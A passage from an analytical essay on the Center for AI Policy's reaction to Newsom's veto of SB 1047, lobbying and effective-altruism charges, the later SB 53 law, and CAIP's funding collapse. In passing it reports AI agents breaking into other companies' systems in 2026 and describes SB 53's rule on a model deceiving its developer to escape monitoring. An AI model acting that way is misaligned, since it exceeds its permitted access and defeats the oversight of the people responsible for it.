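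These events also bear on Newsom's objection about model size, which CAIP had not addressed. The incidents that caused the alarm involved OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rather than the small, specialised models he had worried about in 2024. Small models may yet prove as dangerous, but a law aimed at the biggest developers would have targeted the companies involved in these incidents.

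CAIP had also urged Newsom to reconsider, and he did on several points. In September 2026 he asked state agencies how to require a "kill switch" and outside safety evaluators, ideas that Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, traced in part to the bill Newsom had vetoed. The November recommendations would let the state order an emergency shutdown, which goes further than SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut down their own models. Newsom still seems to doubt that regulation should depend on size, since the recommendations call for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow".

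### The charge of favouring Big Tech

CAIP opened its statement by saying that the veto put "corporate interests and Big Tech" ahead of public safety. Opponents of the bill lobbied heavily. The American Prospect reported that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, hired Jason Kinney, the lobbyist whose birthday party Newsom had notoriously attended during the pandemic, and that the startup incubator Y Combinator hired another lobbyist close to the governor. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, is godfather to Newsom's oldest child, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

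Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) quotes several people on Newsom's motives. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, thought he was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry that causes the biggest swings in the state's income tax revenue. Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, pointed to the risk of angering technology donors before a presidential run. Newsom's spokesman, Bob Salladay, replied that the governor "rejects the friend-or-enemy framing about the tech industry." He said, "We can protect the public and foster innovation at the same time," and noted the AI bills Newsom had signed that month.

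The reply does not refute the charge, because a governor can sign bills on deepfakes and still veto the one the industry most wants to stop. The lobbying shows that the companies had access to Newsom, but it does not prove the charge, since he may have agreed with them anyway. He had already opposed tight limits on self-driving trucks on similar grounds, and he told Benioff that month, about AI, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that competitiveness."

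"Big Tech" is also too narrow a name for the opposition. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) lists Mozilla, the developer of the Firefox browser, and eight House Democrats from California among those who wanted the bill stopped. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, favoured AI regulation but thought this bill would shut out people who build on open-source models. But Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, supported the bill, and Anthropic mildly favoured it.

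Newsom's later change of course is at least as consistent with following public opinion as with serving the industry. By September 2026 he was responding to growing public alarm about AI, and *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety* (Curi, 2026) described him as a presumptive presidential candidate. CAIP had good grounds for saying that the veto served corporate interests, but outsiders can only guess whether Newsom vetoed the bill for that reason.

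### Would Congress have acted?

Green-Lowe went further in his comments to Politico than CAIP did in its statement, saying that SB 1047 "would have spurred Congress to act" and "could have bought us some time and showed the way forward". He did not explain how in the published remarks. One plausible explanation is that companies facing strict rules in California would have asked Congress for a single national standard. Tony Samp, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told Roll Call to expect more calls for federal legislation to avoid a patchwork of state rules, but he was talking about the bills Newsom had signed.

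Early reports described two compatible reactions to the veto. Punchbowl News' *Newsom’s AI safety veto gives GOP regulatory skeptics ammo* reported that it had encouraged Republicans who wanted to kill AI rules put forward by the Senate Commerce Committee and the Biden administration. Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) described renewed calls for Congress to regulate.

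Congress then did very little on AI for more than a year. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), last updated that December, listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes.

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. By 4 December there were three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, but none had become law. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much as CAIP had proposed in 2024.

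This record fits Green-Lowe's claim, since California did not act and neither did Congress. But Congress had not acted before the veto either, and nobody can observe what it would have done if Newsom had signed. Any effect of the veto is also hard to separate from later events. The 2024 election brought in an administration that, according to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), spent months dismissing concerns about AI and national security while trying to override state AI safety laws. Bullock dates the shift in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. The July bills came within days of OpenAI's admission that its agent had broken into other companies' systems.

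If SB 1047 had become law, it might have spurred Congress to pass strong national rules, or to override California's and put little in their place. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. The closest test is SB 53, the narrower AI safety law that California passed in 2025. More than a year later, Congress had not passed a federal counterpart. This is slight evidence against Green-Lowe's view, although a weaker law would also have put less pressure on Congress.

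His more modest claim, that the bill could have bought time, is easier to defend because it depends less on Congress. SB 1047's reporting rules would have covered some cases of a model acting without a user's request. In September 2026, after the break-ins, Newsom asked his agencies how to extend the state's reporting rules to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (quoted by Kuang).

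## CAIP among the groups that wanted AI safety law

SB 1047's three sponsors condemned the veto a day before CAIP did. They had campaigned for the bill for months and kept backing it through the August amendments. CAIP joined late and had no known part in the negotiations.

### The sponsors

The CAIS Action Fund led the campaign and defended the amendments most openly. Dan Hendrycks, who directed CAIS, said they reflected "months of constructive dialogue" with industry, startups and academics, according to Pluribus News' *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test*. Calvin presented the cuts as answers to reasonable concerns and pointed out that some changes made the bill stricter. Guidance for auditors became binding rules, and an auditor who knowingly made a material misrepresentation could face a civil penalty. After the veto, Calvin called it "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble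 with the public's safety" in a release from Senator Scott Wiener with statements from all three sponsors.

Economic Security California Action was more concerned with corporate power. In a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, its director, Teri Olle, urged Newsom to sign the amended bill because it was "long past due that we hold Big Tech accountable". The bill also included plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups that could not afford their own. Olle blamed the veto on the influence of "the deep pocketed tech industry".

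Encode Justice, a youth organisation, called the amended bill "a critical step towards responsible development". Its vice president of political affairs, Sunny Gandhi, said after the veto that the bill had "energized youth leaders across the country" and that the group would not stop.

CAIP's veto statement shared Calvin's worry about catastrophe and Olle's complaint about Big Tech.

### Supporters and sceptics outside the campaign

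CAIP was not the only group that wanted stricter measures than SB 1047 but promoted the bill as mild. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had organised an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems, yet its newsletter praised SB 1047 as "balanced, light-touch legislation". The CAIS Action Fund also called the bill light-touch.

FLI responded to the veto more angrily than CAIP did. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre (2024), wrote that the lobbying showed companies wanted to "be accountable to no one". He called for new laws at the state, federal and global levels, while CAIP's statement asked only for another attempt in California.

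Other groups that worried about AI were much less keen on the bill. The Center for Humane Technology was still reviewing the amendments in mid-August. Its policy chief, Casey Mock, told Pluribus News that the bill's scope was too narrow and its accountability measures "too performative relative to the compliance burden imposed". Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project thought legislators should spend their time on harms already happening.

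The sharpest attack from this side came from Eleveld and Jaisimha, the founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that wants AI companies to disclose more about their training data. In *California SB 1047* (2024), they wrote that they had admired the original bill, but that the tech lobby had turned "a watchdog into a lapdog". They compared the amended version to a law that holds an oil company responsible for negligent drilling only after a spill.

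They overstated the cuts. They wrongly claimed that the Attorney General could no longer sue before a model caused harm, and that requirements had become "suggestions", although the main duties were still mandatory. Their comparison describes the incentives more fairly, since the amendments did remove the fines for lapses that caused no harm or imminent danger.

Rob Eleveld and Jai Jaisimha hoped that California would build on the bill if it passed, but feared legislators would decide that SB 1047 "took care of all that" and neglect the subject. CAIP instead expected a partial law to be a step towards a stronger one. California's later experience slightly favours CAIP's view. The state passed a weaker law in 2025, and a year later Newsom asked his agencies how to strengthen it. But he did so after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, so the weaker law may have had little to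 do with his request.

CAIP was unusual among these groups because it was a federal lobby backing a state bill much milder than its own, and because its partners on the letter to Newsom came from outside the AI safety community. Those partners did little to broaden the bill's support, however, because the sponsors had already recruited unions, parents' groups and the National Organization for Women.

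### The effective altruism charge

Opponents often said that the bill's supporters spoke for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members worry that AI could cause human extinction. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a post on the blog From the New World, claimed that "Doomer billionaires" paid the salaries at CAIS and that the bill served only those donors. The post also wrongly claimed that the August amendments had merely renamed the Frontier Model Division as the Board of Frontier Models, when in fact the board already existed.

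The claim about money had some basis. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported that CAIS had received funding from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Politico accurately described CAIP as "a nonprofit with ties to the effective altruism movement". CAIP reproduced that description without objection in *Politico* (2024), a web page of highlights from the article. It had announced its launch on the movement's main online forum in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, which named Lightspeed Grants and private donors as CAIP's first funders. Green-Lowe later wrote that he had been an effective altruist for 15 years.

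Shared beliefs do not prove that donors were giving orders, though. CAIP is also a poor example of a movement buying influence, because Open Philanthropy and several smaller funders concerned with AI safety declined to fund it in 2025.

The wider coalition is also hard to explain as a front for effective altruism, because unions and artists had their own reasons to want limits on AI. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* reproduces the sponsors' tally, which included more than 70 academic researchers, over 120 employees of leading AI companies and over 180 artists. The tally also included more than 4,000 people who called the governor's office in September to ask him to sign.

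While asking for donations in 2025, Green-Lowe said that CAIP had helped change how journalists saw AI safety groups. He said reporters had once treated the groups as a "naive or corrupt pet project sponsored by billionaires" but now cast them as defenders of the public. Other people kept making the accusation. TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* describes similar allegations from OpenAI and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser. Safety groups called the allegations an attempt to intimidate critics, and many of their leaders would speak only anonymously for fear of retaliation.

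By 2026 the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, had put the movement's spending at $5.9 billion over six years, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. That total includes charitable grants and left-leaning political causes, so it is a poor measure of AI lobbying. CAIP's bare minimum budget in 2025 was about $1.6 million a year.

### Newsom's working group and SB 53

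CAIP had asked Newsom to help pass "similar measures" in the next session. Newsom began with the expert group he had announced on the day of the veto. Fei-Fei Li led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley.

Olle told Politico that it was "ironic" to give the job to people who had spoken against safeguards, and doubted that anything meaningful would result. Supporters of the bill also pointed out that Li had an AI startup. Li answered that it would be ironic to leave out the experts who were building AI, and that Big Tech already had the biggest seat at the table.

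The group published a draft in March 2025 and its final report on 17 June, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025). The report was more useful to the bill's supporters than Olle had expected. Semafor's *California governor Gavin Newsom seeks AI guardrails* (2025) quotes its warning that AI could cause "irreversible harms" without proper safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) quotes its main recommendations. The experts wanted developers to disclose their safety practices and report dangerous incidents. They also suggested broader whistleblower protections and stressed independent evaluation. They cited the tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer, as a warning.

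Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, a bill he was already carrying. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, welcomed the new version in July as a "trust-but-verify" approach. Encode sponsored the bill with Olle's organisation and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The CAIS Action Fund was no longer a sponsor, but Calvin had moved to Encode and was central to the new campaign. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

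The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called SB 53 the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, and on most points it was.

| | SB 1047 (final text, vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess each covered model before release; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish and follow a plan for assessing and managing risk; no prescribed tests or ban on risky releases |
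| Audits | Yearly outside audits from 2026 | None required |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10% of the model's computing cost, or 30% for later violations, but only after harm or imminent risk | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

In early September 2025, legislators weakened SB 53 in response to its opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million.

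The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53's enforcement as "much more lenient" than SB 1047's. SB 53's fines are smaller, but the law is tougher in one way. It allows a developer to be fined for breaking its own published plan even if no harm results. Under SB 1047's final text, a developer that skipped its promised safety tests without causing harm would usually have avoided a fine. SB 53's penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

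SB 53 also has a narrower definition of a reportable incident. The theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, counts only if someone is injured or killed. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without an injury, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Many of the break-ins by AI agents in 2026 would probably fall outside this definition, which helps explain why Newsom wanted to widen the rules.

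SB 53 did little to meet Newsom's earlier objection to regulating by size. It kept SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 training operations and applied its main duties only to companies with high revenue. Business groups complained that the bill would miss small firms with powerful models, and quoted a warning from Newsom's experts against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics. Newsom signed it anyway, which suggests that regulating by size was not a decisive objection for him once the duties were light enough.

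The committee listed CAIP among SB 53's registered supporters in September 2025, after CAIP had stopped most of its work. The list does not include the date CAIP registered, so CAIP may have backed an earlier and quite different version of the bill. The committee warned that some groups might not have updated their positions after the latest changes.

The Transparency Coalition was on the same list, although SB 53 required less of developers than SB 1047, which the coalition's founders had called a lapdog. SB 53 was mostly about disclosure, the coalition's main cause.

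CAIP did not lead a letter to Newsom this time. The groups named in StateScoop's *Advocacy groups urge Newsom to sign California’s AI bill* include the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a different organisation with a similar name.

### CAIP's last bill for Congress

CAIP had meanwhile gone back to federal law. In April 2025 it published a new version of its model legislation, the Responsible AI Act of 2025. Green-Lowe described it as more "Republican-friendly" because it relied less on bureaucracy.

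Developers of the most advanced systems would have had to hire outside auditors. A small federal office, with special powers to recruit technical staff, would have checked the audits and could have blocked a system's release if it found them inadequate. This proposal was less intrusive than the 2024 draft, which required government permits at four stages, but it still let the government block a release, which neither California bill did.

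The new draft also narrowed private lawsuits to those brought by groups of people who had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage from an AI disaster, though the federal government could sue over major security risks. The largest data centres would have had to meet security standards and identify their customers, and wholesalers to report sales of 100 or more specialised AI chips in a quarter. The government would have kept emergency powers to stop a system that was causing a catastrophe or escaping control.

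Green-Lowe said these proposals were as strong as CAIP could make them without losing its audience. When its lobbyists brought up a ban or pause on superintelligence research, congressional staff responded with "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting. Staff listened more respectfully to the idea of mandatory audits, but CAIP still had no sponsor for the bill when it ran short of money.

### Why the money ran out

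In May 2025 CAIP had about $150,000 left, enough for little more than a month of expenses. Green-Lowe wrote that donors had given six-figure sums in 2024 after a single half-hour video call. A year later, funding had fallen by more than half. Some funders said they had better options or no longer believed in political work, and others had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a good use of money. He said none of them specifically criticized CAIP's work.

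He blamed the problem mainly on the funders. In his series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that the field had three researchers for every advocate and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He wrote that academic researchers dominated the major funders' staff, judged grants too informally and undervalued politics.

In a September 2025 post-mortem, a former colleague agreed with much of this but put more of the blame on CAIP. People familiar with the funding had told the writer that CAIP hired too quickly, put some employees in the wrong jobs and lacked technical expertise. Staff also disagreed about strategy, and two members of the founding team left early. Green-Lowe's own account partly supports the point about hiring, since he wrote that in 2024 he was hiring suitable people as fast as he could find them.

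CAIP stopped most of its work in June, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. In CAIP's last regular newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus listed eight federal bills that the group had endorsed and did not mention SB 1047. CAIP kept a small reserve for confidential reviews of federal legislation and for a network of volunteers. It said restarting would take about $150,000 a month for at least six months, or $900,000.

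Neither Green-Lowe's appeal nor the post-mortem credits CAIP with any effect on SB 1047. Green-Lowe listed 406 meetings with congressional offices and three cases in which offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills, but left out the letter to Newsom. The omission is telling because he was trying to persuade donors that CAIP had achieved a great deal. He did discuss the California campaign, which he considered partly successful because it brought in Hollywood actors, and he used Newsom's veto as an example of how members of Congress can put pressure on a state. The post-mortem was more modest about CAIP's work as a whole, saying "we don't really know" what impact it had.
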